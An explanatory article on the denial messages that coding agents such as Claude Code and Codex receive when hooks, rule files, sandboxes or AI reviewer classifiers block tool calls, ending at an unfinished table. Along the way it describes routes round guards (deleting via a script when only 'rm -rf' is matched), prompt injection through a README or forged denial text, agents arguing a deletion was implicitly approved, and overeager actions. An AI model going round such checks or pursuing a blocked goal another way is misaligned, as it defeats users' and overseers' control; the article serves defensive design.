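# Denial and guidance messages for AI agents: what an agent is told when an action is blocked

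## What an agent is told when an action is blocked

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools. It runs shell commands, edits files or sends email, reads the results, and decides what to do next. Developers usually restrict these calls with permission rules, sandboxes and sometimes a second model, any of which can block a call. When that happens, the agent usually receives some text, called the denial message, in place of the result. The message is often a single line, and whoever wrote it may have thought of it as an error string, but the agent has little other information for choosing its next action. It may repeat the call, find a safer one, ask the user, stop and report, or carry on as if the call had worked and make up the result.

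### One turn of the loop

Suppose that a user, Ana, asks a coding agent to clear old build files out of a project in `/home/ana/shop`. The agent finds a folder at `build/cache/old` and proposes the command `rm -rf build/cache/old`, which deletes the folder and everything in it. `build/cache` is a symbolic link, a pointer to another place on the disk, and it leads to `/srv/shared/cache`, where Ana's colleagues also keep files. The command would therefore delete a folder outside the project, even though the path looks harmless. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* describe a similar case and advise that a check should follow the links first and then compare where they end, because the text of a path doesn't show where it leads.

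At this point the model has only produced a request, and nothing on the disk has changed. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents a format in which the request consists of an identifier, the tool's name and the tool's input. The harness, which is the software that runs the model's tool calls and controls what text the model receives, passes the request to a guard. A guard is any check that can block a call, whether it is a fixed rule, a program, another model or a person who clicks "no".

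If the guard allows the call, the harness runs it and adds the output to the conversation as a tool result. If the guard blocks the call, the harness doesn't run it and adds a different text as the tool result. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, gives a nearly identical example. A hook, which is a program that the harness runs before or after a tool call, finds `rm -rf` in the proposed command and returns a decision to deny. Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. No tool produced the returned text, and *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a design for access control, calls it a synthetic tool result. In a sandbox, the command starts, but the operating system refuses the forbidden operation, and the agent may see only whatever error the command prints.

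The model now receives the conversation again, with the new entry at the end, and chooses what to do next. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, call this the decision step and stress that the failure reaches the model only as text in that history.

The harness can also mark the result as an error. Anthropic's format has an optional field for this, `is_error`, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects agents to outside tools, has `isError`. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the MCP specification, separates two kinds of failure. Tool execution errors, such as a date in the past, come back as tool results with the flag set, and the software on the agent's side should pass them to the model. Protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, come back as a different kind of reply, which that software may or may not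 pass on. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page for developers who use its TypeScript library, says the model never sees a protocol error. The specification's examples of tool execution errors do not include a refused permission, so a developer has to decide how to report one, and a refusal sent as a protocol error may never reach the agent. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal the standard's maintainers accepted, reclassified input validation errors for this reason. It argues that a model can correct a malformed call only if the error text enters its context.

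The flag marks a call as failed but doesn't distinguish a crashed server from a deliberate refusal. Anthropic warns that Claude may call the tool again after a flagged result, and advises developers to cap the number of retries.

### The same block in five wordings

Here are five things that Ana's agent might receive after the guard stops its command.

| Denial | Text returned to the agent |
|---|---|
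| Silent | (an empty tool result) |
| Bare | Tool call denied. |
| With the cause | Tool call denied: the target folder is outside the project. |
| With the broken rule | Tool call denied: the target folder is outside the project. This session may delete files only under /home/ana/shop. The path build/cache/old leads to /srv/shared/cache/old. |
| With a next step | The text above, followed by: Do not delete this folder by any other command. Finish the rest of the cleanup and tell the user that this folder remains. |

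The silent denial is especially bad for this particular command, because `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds. Anthropic's format makes the content of a tool result optional, so an empty one is perfectly valid, and without an error flag the agent has every reason to conclude that the folder is gone and to tell Ana so. With a search or a database query, an empty result reads as "no matches". *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a paper on retrieval tools that refuse, cites earlier work by Singh for the observation that agents treat an empty payload as data. (A silent hook is another matter. In Claude Code a hook that finishes without output has made no decision, and the call moves on to the ordinary permission check.)

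A bare denial prevents that mistake. The agent can infer that the call did not run and that the folder still exists, but not why. The guard may block all deletions or only the deletion of this folder, it may have timed out, or Ana may have pressed "no". Each cause calls for a different next action, and an agent that guesses the fault was temporary will send the command again.

If the message gives the cause, the agent can work out that deletion is generally allowed and that it can continue with the other build files. It may still not understand why this call was blocked, since `build/cache/old` looks like a path inside the project. The version with the rule and the resolved path explains why. More usefully, it lets the agent predict which later calls would be blocked and skip them. The agent could also notice if the guard's decision rested on a factual error.

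Naming a rule can mislead an agent if the rule describes the command and not the harm. Suppose the message is "commands beginning with rm -rf are not allowed". The UT Austin slides point out that such a rule does not stop the same deletion inside `bash -c` or a script. An agent that takes the message literally could conclude that it may delete the files with another command.

The last version leaves the agent less to work out, because the agent does not have to decide whether to look for a way around the block or accept it. However, someone has to know in advance the right next step for every situation in which the guard might block an action.

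The fullest message has most of the pieces that later sections compare: the verdict (the call did not run), the cause (what about this call set off the guard), the rule (the standing policy), the evidence (the fact the guard relied on, here the destination of the link) and the next step. Whether the agent may retry is a separate piece, which messages often leave out. "Ask the user to confirm" implies that the same call may succeed later, while "denied" doesn't indicate whether it could. Real messages combine these pieces in different ways. For example, a sample hook in Anthropic's guide produces a line that begins with a verdict ("Blocked:"), then gives some evidence (the file name) and a rule (the protected pattern that the file matched), but no next step.

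### Who writes the message and where it goes

A developer can write the text before the agent runs, as in that sample hook. A program can also fill in a template with details of the blocked call, or a model that reviews the call can write its reasons during the review. Parts of the same message may differ in reliability. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that checks each call against a formally written policy. The guard computes one part of its message, a record of the failed rules and the supporting evidence. Nobody verifies the other part, which is a plain-language hint such as an instruction to ask the customer for confirmation.

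The harness also determines where the text goes. The obvious place is the tool result, which Anthropic's format delivers inside a message with the role of user. A harness can also add a sentence after the result, in the same message or in a new user turn. It can also delete the failed call and its result from the history and leave only a note about them. This saves space but removes the agent's record of what it tried. Woo and colleagues treat placement and history as experimental variables separate from the wording.

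### Correctable denials, final denials and false blocks

The words "outside the project" could describe any of the three kinds of denial, so Ana's agent cannot tell which kind it has received or what to do about the shared folder.

The denial is correctable if the agent can lift it by meeting a condition. If the policy lets Ana approve deletions outside the project, the agent should tell her where the link leads, ask for her approval, and repeat the call only if she agrees. Sankar and colleagues' guard produces many correctable denials in customer service, such as when the agent tries to change an order without the customer's confirmation or cancel a flight before looking up the reservation.

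A final denial has no such condition. If the shared cache is not Ana's to delete, her approval does not lift the denial, and the agent should leave the folder alone, finish whatever else the task permits and report what it left undone. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, the policy does not let the agent cancel a non-refundable ticket even when the customer has agreed and every other requirement is met.

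A false block stops an action that was safe and authorized. For instance, Ana might ask the agent to remove `/srv/shared/cache/old`, which belongs to her project, and the guard might block the removal because its list of her project folders is outdated. In Sankar and colleagues' system, two rules are stricter than the written policy they implement, and some calls fail because of faults in the adapter, the software that collects facts for the guard. After a false block, the agent should report the mismatch so that a person can correct the guard, or find another permitted way to achieve the same result. It should not bypass the guard, because false and correct blocks can look identical to the agent, and an agent that evades blocks it believes are mistaken will eventually evade a correct one.

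Researchers who study these messages often report recovery, meaning legitimate completion of a step or task after a block. An increase in the share of blocked steps that eventually go through is good for correctable denials and false blocks, but bad for final denials, where it means the agent found a gap in the guard. An average over all three kinds can rise because of either change.

Woo and colleagues classify permission denials as errors that the agent cannot fix, and say it should respond by stopping and telling the user. This is a sensible default and is right for final denials, but it is too coarse for a system in which the user can approve the blocked action.

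### Messages that arrive after the action

Harnesses can run a check before a call or after it has finished, when a deleted folder is already gone. The two kinds of check can look alike in a configuration file. According to the *Hooks Reference* for Command Code, a smaller coding agent, a hook that exits with code 2 before a call makes the harness skip the call and give the model the reason as the tool result. The same code from a hook that runs after the call is only advisory, even though the setting for it is called "block".

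If a message sent after an action has run uses the word "blocked", the agent could believe that nothing happened. So the message has to make clear that the action took place. It should also explain what is wrong with the result, what needs checking, and whether anything can be undone. One way to do this is to leave the original output unchanged and attach a notice to it. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which covers tools that fail without an error, puts the raw result in one field and the notice about the violated expectation in another.

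Telling an agent to retry is riskier for a write or a payment than for deleting a folder, which does little harm if repeated. Woo and colleagues warn that repeating a write or a payment may duplicate it, and that the first attempt may have succeeded even if it timed out.

### Advice and enforcement

The wording of the message doesn't change what the guard permits. In Ma and colleagues' design, the agent may replan or ask for clarification after a denial, but the verdict stands and a repeated call is subject to the same rules. Sankar and colleagues' guard also checks a corrected call from scratch, no matter how closely the agent followed the hint.

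A guard blocks only the actions it covers, though, and developers who rely on a message's wording to cover the rest are relying on the model's cooperation. If Ana's only guard is a rule against commands that begin with `rm -rf`, a script could still delete the folder. Only the sentence "do not delete this folder by any other command" protects against that, and the agent may ignore it. An operating-system sandbox around the shell would protect the folder whether or not the agent obeys, because it also confines the processes that the shell starts.

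That cooperation can fail when an outsider misleads the model through prompt injection. Ma and colleagues explain that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so text planted in a web page, an email or a file sits in the same context as the user's request, and the model may follow it as though it came from the user. Ana's agent might have proposed its command because someone added an instruction to the project's README file to delete everything in the shared cache. The denial message would then go to an agent that is partly following an attacker's instructions, and a next step suggested in the message may help the attacker. Denial messages also arrive as tool results, so an attacker who controls a tool's output can write text that looks like a denial.

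### How researchers measure the effect

Task success is the share of tasks that end in the state the user wanted, usually as judged by an automatic checker. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For each of N attack cases, let U be 1 if the user's task succeeds and A be 1 if the attack succeeds, with each 0 otherwise. The two rates are then ΣU/N and ΣA/N. Either rate can mislead on its own, since an agent that gives up at the first denial may have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Ma and colleagues therefore also report ΣU(1 − A)/N, the share of cases in which the user's task succeeds and the attack fails.

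Recovery has no single definition. Sankar and colleagues count a denied action as recovered if it later runs after the agent has met the missing requirement. An action that the policy forbids outright can never count on this measure, so a low rate may reflect the mix of denials more than the quality of the messages. Of the cases with at least one denial, Ma and colleagues count those in which the agent still completes the user's task. If the agent gives up on the shared folder after a final denial and finishes the rest of Ana's cleanup, it has done the right thing, and this can count as a recovery under Ma and colleagues' measure but not under Sankar and colleagues'.

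Repeated denials help show whether an agent took in the refusal. Sankar and colleagues compare the number of blocked calls with the number of distinct denied actions, so three attempts at one deletion count as three blocked calls but one denied action. Ma and colleagues record whether the agent keeps triggering denials after the first. Fewer repeats may mean that the agent took in the refusal, but it may also have abandoned the task or found a command that the guard does not recognize.

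## Denial texts written in advance: permission rules, hooks and sandboxes

Most denial messages are written before the task they interrupt begins. Someone wrote them into a script or rule file, or they are standard operating system errors. The agent therefore gets the same message whether it was tidying a project or following an instruction planted in a README. How useful the message is depends on what its author could foresee and on whether the harness passes it to the model.

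### A blocked call in Claude Code

Before each tool call, Claude Code runs any matching hook registered for the `PreToolUse` event. The hook receives JSON containing the tool's name, the proposed command, the working directory and the path to a file that holds the conversation so far. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, this file may lag behind the live conversation. A hook could read that file to find what the user asked for, but Anthropic's sample blocking hooks check only the command or the file path.

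A Claude Code hook can block a tool call by printing a JSON object that sets `permissionDecision` to "deny" and gives the explanation in `permissionDecisionReason`, or by writing the explanation to standard error and exiting with code 2. Either way, Claude Code skips the call and Claude reads the explanation. If a hook prints JSON and also exits with code 2, the reason in the JSON replaces the error text, and the call is blocked even if the JSON sets `permissionDecision` to "allow".

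Anthropic documents the string that reaches the model when a hook blocks a call through its exit code. Its sample script stops any command that starts with `rm` and writes "Blocked: rm commands are not allowed". Claude gets that sentence as the tool's error, after a prefix that the script's author did not write. The prefix opens with "PreToolUse:Bash hook error" and then gives the script's path, so the agent learns that a hook stopped the call and where that hook is stored. The words "hook error" are unfortunate, because the hook did what its author intended, and Claude Code uses the same opening when a hook is broken. If a developer sets `onFailure` to "block", a crashed or missing script also stops the call, and the message continues with a note that the hook failed, followed by the program's error output. The agent therefore has to read past the shared prefix to tell a deliberate refusal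 from a crash. After the refusal, it should give up the deletion and carry on with other commands, whereas after a crash, every call that the hook covers will fail until somebody repairs the script.

The sample's wording is also broader than its check. The script tests whether the command begins with the letters `rm`, so it allows `cd build && rm -r cache` but blocks `rmdir`, a separate command that removes only empty folders. An agent that believes the message will avoid deletions that the script would have allowed.

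A more detailed message helps the agent notice this kind of mismatch. One sample hook in Anthropic's guide searches for `.env` anywhere in the path, so it would also block an edit to `src/app.environment.ts`. Its message names the file and the matched pattern, so the agent can see that the pattern matched the wrong file and tell the user. The agent could not work this out from "Destructive command blocked by hook", the reason given in Anthropic's main JSON example.

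### Which text reaches the model

A hook can return several kinds of text, and Claude Code sends them to different readers.

| What a `PreToolUse` hook returns | What happens to the call | Who reads the text |
|---|---|---|
| "deny" with a reason | Claude Code blocks it | Claude |
| "ask" with a reason | Claude Code asks the user | The user, or Claude if nobody can answer and Claude Code denies the call |
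| "allow" with a reason | It usually runs without a prompt | Neither (debug log only) |
| Error text and exit code 2 | Claude Code blocks it | Claude |
| Plain error text and exit code 1 | It normally goes ahead | The user, who sees the first line |
| Plain error text and exit code 0 | It goes through the ordinary permission check | Neither (debug log only) |
| `systemMessage` | No effect of its own | The user |
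| `additionalContext` | No effect of its own | Claude, beside the tool result |

The reason attached to "ask" can reach either the user or Claude. A developer who doesn't realize this might phrase it as a question for the user, such as "This deletes shared files. Continue?" In an unattended run, Claude gets the same words as the explanation of a denial and could take the question as addressed to itself. "This command deletes shared files and needs the user's approval" works for both readers.

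Developers can easily use exit code 1 by mistake, because it is the usual Unix code for failure. Claude Code treats it as a fault in the hook and normally lets the action go ahead. The user then sees part of the denial message, while the agent receives the command's ordinary output. A hook that exceeds its time limit also fails to block the call, unless the developer has set `onFailure`.

The same script can lose its effect if a developer attaches it to a different event. `PermissionRequest` hooks run when Claude Code is about to ask the user for permission. Claude Code ignores exit code 2 from these hooks and discards the error text. To refuse permission, the hook must return a JSON decision, which has a `message` field that Claude reads and an `interrupt` field that stops Claude altogether.

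Command Code also sends the model the reason in the JSON if there is one. Otherwise it sends only the first line of standard error, or, if that is missing too, a generic sentence with the hook's name and exit code. If a script printed the cause on the first line of standard error and the next step on the second, Claude would receive both in Claude Code, but Command Code's model would receive only the cause.

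Developers who build their own agents can write the refusal inside the application. In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for this purpose, the hook is a function that returns the same decision and reason fields, and it can use any data the application has. In a shop's customer-service agent, it could look up the order and include its shipping status in the reason. The programmer still writes the sentence in advance, but the function fills in facts from the current task. An SDK function that exceeds its time limit blocks the call, unlike an ordinary command hook.

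Claude Code's prewritten text can prompt an agent to retry a call that a hook has denied. In auto mode, where an AI reviewer checks actions, a subagent (a second agent that handles part of a task) delivers its report through a tool called `SubagentHandback`. If a hook denies that call, Claude Code tells the subagent that the report did not arrive and to call the tool again. It does this up to three times, and if the hook keeps refusing, the subagent ends without delivering a report through the tool. A developer who blocks reports containing a password therefore needs to state in the denial reason what the subagent must remove, or it may send the same report again.

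### Text added after a call has run or failed

A `PostToolUse` hook runs after a tool succeeds. It can add a sentence beside the result or replace the output. It can also return the decision "block", but the tool has already run, so this only places a reason next to the original output, as in Command Code. Anthropic warns that replacing the output changes only what Claude sees, and that Claude may proceed on a false assumption if the hook removes error details Claude needs.

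Anthropic's example of an added sentence is for a file that a program generates from another file: "This file is generated. Edit src/schema.ts and run `bun generate` instead." This gives the agent the cause and the next step, but no explicit instruction about the edit it has just made.

Anthropic also advises developers to phrase added context as facts about the project. Text that looks like a system command from outside the conversation can trigger Claude's defenses against prompt injection, and Claude then shows the text to the user instead of treating it as context. Anthropic gives no figures for how often this happens. The defense is reasonable, because attackers can inject prompts through error text. Anthropic's own example contains two imperatives, so the advice is probably more about avoiding text that claims a system's authority than about avoiding imperatives.

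If added context exceeds 10,000 characters, Claude Code saves it to a file and gives Claude the path and a preview of at most 2,000 characters. It doesn't ask Claude to open the file, so Claude may not read a next step that comes at the end of a long report.

When a tool starts and then fails, Claude Code runs `PostToolUseFailure` hooks, which can put an explanation beside the error. These hooks don't run after a denial or after Claude Code rejects a call for malformed input. A developer can therefore use them to explain sandbox errors but not deny rules.

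### Deny rules and the user's "no"

A deny rule in Claude Code is much shorter than a hook. When a hook adds rules through a permission update, each entry has a tool name, an optional pattern for the input, and a behavior of allow, deny or ask. There is no field for a reason, so the agent can't learn from the rule why the administrator wanted it.

Anthropic nevertheless recommends the permission system over hooks for a hard prohibition, because the filter that decides whether a hook runs on a given shell command is only best-effort. The permission system gives a poorer explanation of the denial, but developers can combine the two, since `PreToolUse` hooks also run on calls that a rule will deny. The hook gives the reason, and the rule still applies if the hook's pattern misses a variant of the command.

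A user who refuses a call knows what the task is for, but clicking "no" doesn't pass any of that knowledge on to the agent. If Ana refuses the deletion of `build/cache/old` without a comment, the agent can't tell whether she objects to the command, the folder or the whole cleanup. If she adds "leave that one, my colleagues still use it", the agent knows why this call was refused and what to do next, and it can finish the rest. This requires her to be at the keyboard and willing to type.

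When a session can't show a permission prompt, as with background subagents in non-interactive mode, Claude Code denies any call that needs permission unless a hook allows it. No one has reviewed the action, but an agent may take the denial as the user's refusal and abandon something the user would have approved. The denial text should therefore make clear that no one was available to answer. A `PermissionRequest` hook can supply this text in its `message` field.

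### runok: a rule that suggests another command

runok, an open-source program that checks shell commands against a file of rules, has the fields that Claude Code's rules lack. Each deny rule can include a `message` and a `fix_suggestion`. In runok's *Denial feedback*, the example for coding agents concerns npm and pnpm, two programs that install JavaScript packages:

```yaml
rules:
  - deny: 'npm install'
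    message: 'Use pnpm instead of npm.'
    fix_suggestion: 'pnpm install'
```

Suppose that runok is set up as a `PreToolUse` hook and the agent proposes `npm install`. The rule matches, and runok returns a denial with its text in `permissionDecisionReason`. In the format that runok documents for another command, Claude would receive:

```text
denied: npm install (Use pnpm instead of npm.) [suggestion: pnpm install]
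```

The agent now knows that its command was blocked and has an instruction and an exact command to try. It isn't told why the project uses pnpm, but it hardly needs to know. A text written in advance works well here because the two commands do the same job and the replacement is right for almost any task in the project.

If the agent follows the suggestion, `pnpm install` is a new tool call, so Claude Code runs the hook again and applies its own deny and ask rules. This second check is necessary because `fix_suggestion` is only a string that somebody typed, and it may conflict with another rule. One of runok's examples denies `rm -rf /` and suggests `rm -rf ./build`, while another denies `rm -rf *`. If a user copied both into one file, and the asterisk matches any target, the second rule would block the command that the first one suggests. The agent would waste a turn on a second denial,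 but that is better than the harness running a suggested command without checking it and doing something the user has banned.

A suggested command can also be allowed by every rule and still be wrong for the task, because the rule's author had a different task in mind. `git clean -fd` deletes files that the version-control program git does not track, but it leaves files that the project has told git to ignore, which usually include build output. If Ana's agent tried to remove an old build folder and followed this suggestion, it could leave the folder in place and delete new source files that she had not yet added to git.

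The message and the suggestion can also contradict each other. One runok example blocks `git push --force`, which overwrites history on a server, with the message "Force-pushing to the remote is prohibited" and suggests `git push --force-with-lease`. The suggested command is also a force-push, although git refuses it if the branch on the server has changed unexpectedly. An agent could reasonably follow either the message or the suggestion. A second version of the rule removes the conflict by recommending the same command "for safer force pushes".

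A Claude Code hook can rewrite a call instead of denying it. To replace an npm command, the hook returns `pnpm install` in a field called `updatedInput`, and Claude Code checks the new command against its permission rules. This saves the agent a turn, but the agent may continue as if it had used npm unless the hook adds a note.

runok's maintainers say that a suggestion lets the agent retry automatically. Documentation of this kind shows what text the agent receives, and it takes an experiment to find out whether agents follow that text or do better because of it.

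### Sandbox errors

Suppose that an operating-system sandbox lets Ana's agent write only inside `/home/ana/shop`. When the agent tries to delete the folder behind the link, it might get this:

```text
Exit code 1
rm: cannot remove 'build/cache/old/main.o': Permission denied
```

The first line follows Claude Code's format for a shell command that ran and failed, and the rest is whatever the command printed. The message doesn't mention a sandbox. Linux gives the same error when a file belongs to another user, so a competent agent may respond as a system administrator would, by changing the file's permissions or trying again with greater privileges. Against a sandbox, those attempts are at best a waste of time, and they can look like an effort to break out.

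A sandbox error can come after a command has already made changes, whereas a hook's denial guarantees that the command didn't run. If a script hits a sandbox limit on its tenth line, the first nine have already run, so the agent should check the current state before it retries or reports. The error may also never reach the agent. Some scripts ignore failed steps and finish with exit code 0, and Claude Code shortens long error output by cutting out the middle, which may contain the one relevant line of a build log.

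Because the tool did start, a `PostToolUseFailure` hook can supply some of the missing explanation. It could check the error for "Permission denied" and add "This session can write only under /home/ana/shop." The agent can then compare the path with the limit. The hook can't be certain that the sandbox caused the failure, so "The sandbox blocked this command" would sometimes be false, but the message about the write limit is true either way.

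An agent should be able to tell when the sandbox has blocked a command, because some of these blocks can be resolved. In Claude Code, a network request from a sandboxed command can prompt the user for permission, and Claude can ask to run a command outside the sandbox. An agent that mistakes a sandbox block for a file permissions error has no reason to make that request.

According to GitHub's *Hooks reference*, the Copilot cloud agent runs with all tool permissions granted in advance and shows no permission dialogs, while a firewall restricts its network access. By default the agent can reach only GitHub and Copilot hostnames, and an administrator has to add a rule for any other. When the firewall blocks a command's connection, the failure can look much like a server outage. Retrying makes sense only for an outage, and with no user to ask during the run, the best the agent can do is name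 the unreachable host in its report.

### Removing a tool from view

A harness can also avoid a denial by not offering the tool. The model chooses from a list of available tools, and the agent normally plans without any that aren't listed. Claude Code withholds two tools in non-interactive runs that have no way to receive their prompts: `AskUserQuestion`, which asks the user multiple-choice questions, and `ExitPlanMode`, which presents a plan for approval. Offering them and then denying every call would waste turns, because the agent could do nothing to lift the denial.

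The disadvantage is that the agent doesn't learn that a restriction exists. It can't tell the user that it would have asked a question, and it may look for another way to get the same result. For example, an agent without a file-editing tool can still edit files through the shell. A developer also can't use this method to block only one kind of command. Ana's agent needs the shell for its cleanup, so hiding the shell to prevent a bad `rm` would stop the whole task.

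An agent may call a tool that isn't available, perhaps because the tool's name appears earlier in the conversation. Claude Code rejects the call before any hook runs, as it does for any unknown tool name. The agent is then likely to conclude that it got the name wrong, and may try variants. Hiding a tool therefore works best from the start of a session.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who writes the text | What the text can reflect about the task | Does it name an alternative? | Can the agent tell a block from a broken tool? |
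|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hook | The hook's author, with a prefix from Claude Code on the exit-code route | The proposed call, plus the conversation file if the script reads it | If the author adds one | Usually, but "hook error" can introduce both a refusal and a crash |
| Agent SDK function | The application's developer | The call and anything the application knows | If the developer adds one | Yes, if the reason is clear |
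| Claude Code deny rule | Claude Code's developers, since the rule has no field for a reason | At most the call and the rule that matched | The rule has no field for one | Depends on Claude Code's standard wording |
| runok rule | The rule's author | Only what the author expected when writing the rule | Yes, in `fix_suggestion` | Yes, the text begins with "denied" |
| User's "no" without a comment | The harness's developers | Nothing of what the user knows | No | Yes, if the harness attributes the refusal to the user |
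| User's "no" with a comment | The user | The whole task, as the user understands it | If the user adds one | Yes |
| Sandbox error | Developers of the operating system and of the command | Only the operation that failed | Rarely | Often not |
| Hidden tool | Nobody, unless the agent calls the tool anyway | Nothing | No | No, a call to it looks like a mistaken name |

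## Denials written by an AI reviewer: Claude Code auto mode and Cursor Auto-review

A person who reviews a command can compare it with what they asked for, which a prewritten rule can't do, but people who see dozens of permission prompts a day tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Auto mode replaces most of those prompts with a classifier, a second model that judges the proposed call against the user's messages. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review. In both products, the agent gets a reason for the block and normally keeps working.

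### How auto mode reaches a decision

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a matching allow, ask or deny rule usually determines how Claude Code handles a call before it reaches the classifier. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that would permit almost any code, such as one that covers every Python command, because they would let the riskiest calls skip review.

Claude Code then approves read-only calls and edits to files in the working directory, except for edits to some protected paths. The user can check the approved edits later through version control. Nearly everything else, mostly shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier. The command `rm -rf build/cache/old` from Ana's agent would go to the classifier unless one of her rules matched it.

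The classifier described in the March post works in two stages. The first outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage receives the same input with an instruction to reason carefully, and can overturn the first stage's decision. Most calls pass the first stage, so Anthropic spends compute on reasoning only for the flagged ones. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and Anthropic now uses Sonnet 5 by default.

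The classifier works from rules written in ordinary prose. Anthropic divides the blocking rules into two groups. Hard-deny rules apply whatever the user wants, so their denials are final. The built-in hard-deny rule covers data exfiltration, or sending private data to an outside destination. Soft-deny rules block destructive actions unless an exception applies or the user explicitly requests the action, so their denials are usually correctable. The request has to describe the action itself, so "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

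A user can also set a limit in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes, even those the default rules allow, until the user lifts the limit. The limit stays in force even if Claude judges that it has served its purpose. The classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time. Anthropic warns that the limit can therefore be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

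### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier receives the user's messages, Claude's tool calls other than simple lookups, and CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude also reads. Claude Code leaves Claude's messages and the results of tool calls out of the requests it sends to the classifier.

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. An agent about to delete something may write that the user implicitly approved it earlier, or that the target belongs to the agent. Such a claim may be an honest mistake. The classifier is supposed to check approval and ownership against what the user wrote, and it can do that more reliably without reading the agent's arguments.

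Tool results, by contrast, are missing because a classifier that read them could be misled by the same prompt injection as the agent. The classifier often doesn't need them anyway. If a file contains instructions to post the project's passwords to a website, the classifier can detect, without reading the file, that the resulting request is outside what the user asked for.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It let through the fewest dangerous actions when given only tool calls, but then it blocked things users had plainly requested. The set is small, so it gives the design only modest support.

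The restriction hides some useful facts from the classifier. If Ana's agent lists `build/cache` and finds that it is a link to a shared folder, the classifier doesn't receive the listing, because it is a tool result, and may mistake the deletion for an ordinary cleanup. Ana could avoid this by noting in CLAUDE.md that the cache is shared, which would inform both models. Claude Code now also collects some facts for the classifier directly. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it runs `git status` and passes on the output.

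OpenAI made a different choice for Codex, its coding agent, whose reviewer is also called Auto-review but is separate from Cursor's. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer typically sees relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. Such a reviewer could learn where Ana's link leads, but it could also read an attacker's text or the agent's attempts to justify its actions.

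### What the agent receives after a block

In the March design, the agent receives a denial as a tool result containing a reason and an instruction to treat the boundary in good faith. Anthropic explains that this means finding a safer path and not trying to get around the block. The instruction is general, so the agent has to work out for itself what would be safer in its task.

In most sessions, the reason is now only the name of the rule that the classifier matched, such as "[Data Exfiltration]", with no written explanation. This is enough if the command does one thing. If a thirty-line script is blocked with the label "[Production Deploy]", the agent has to guess which line caused the block. The label also doesn't show whether the rule is hard or soft, so the agent can't tell whether asking the user could help. Anthropic doesn't report whether agents recover less often with the shorter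 text.

The agent can resolve some blocks without the user. For example, the classifier blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` when nothing in the conversation it receives shows what the variable contains, because it can't determine what the command would delete. If Claude resubmits the command with the actual path, the classifier can evaluate that specific deletion. A label alone would give Claude little help here, but the message "Write out the full path" would tell it exactly what to do and would be shorter than most explanations.

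Other blocks need the user's approval, in a message that names both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For a force-push, that could be the branch it would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. If the agent asks "May I delete /srv/shared/cache/old?" and Ana types "yes", the block may remain, because the classifier may receive her answer without the question. The agent would do better to ask Ana to name the folder in her reply. She can also open the list of denied actions and mark this one for retry, and Claude Code then sends the agent a message that it may try again. An approval normally covers one action, so a later deletion would need another approval.

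Sometimes a call doesn't run because the classifier never reached a verdict. A separate safety filter may block the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Anthropic says that Claude Code then tells Claude that the action has not been judged unsafe, and that it should continue with other tasks and not retry. Before version 2.1.225, Claude got the same message as when the classifier blocks an action, and could have abandoned a good approach as dangerous. In a different failure, Anthropic's server returns no verdict, and the message tells Claude whether one retry could help.

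Agents sometimes pursue a blocked goal by another route, and OpenAI addresses this more explicitly than Anthropic does. After a denial, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's rationale and tells it not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, which is broader than banning a single command. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise has to stop and ask the user.

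OpenAI says that in its internal use, Codex continues after a denial and finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. Without a comparison to a bare refusal, it's unclear whether the wording of the denial contributed to this. The remaining cases aren't necessarily failures, since some of the denials may have been final.

### When blocks repeat

Auto mode pauses after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Anthropic published these limits in March, and they remain in force. Users can't change them.

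The limits matter because a classifier that blocks one dangerous action may miss a later one. Suppose an agent proposes a series of dangerous actions and the classifier misses each with a probability of 17%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%, after three attempts, and about 98% after twenty. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that blocks an action will probably block a close variant, but each extra attempt still gives it another chance to fail.

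In March, Claude Code ended the process when an unattended run reached either limit, because there was nobody to ask. Anthropic says Claude Code now blocks the action but lets the run continue, if the run is non-interactive and the developer hasn't supplied a tool to answer permission prompts. A few false blocks therefore no longer destroy hours of work, but the limit also no longer stops an agent that keeps proposing dangerous actions, so only the review of each call can block them.

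Missing verdicts can have a harsher effect than repeated refusals. Anthropic says an unattended run ends with an error if the server returns ten responses in a row without a safety verdict. That makes sense if the review service is down, because the agent can't do much until the service is back.

Codex interrupts the current turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten within the last fifty reviews. This rolling window suits long sessions better than Claude Code's running total. At Anthropic's published false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that made only safe calls would collect twenty false blocks after about 5,000 calls, and Claude Code would pause even if the blocks were days apart.

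In Claude Code, a human refusal can stop work sooner than a classifier denial. Anthropic says that the turn stops if the user answers "No" without a comment to a prompt from the main conversation. If the user adds a comment, Claude continues.

### How often the classifier is wrong

In March, Anthropic published error rates for three test sets. The first contains real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The second contains real overeager actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and the third contains generated attempts to send sensitive data out.

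| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
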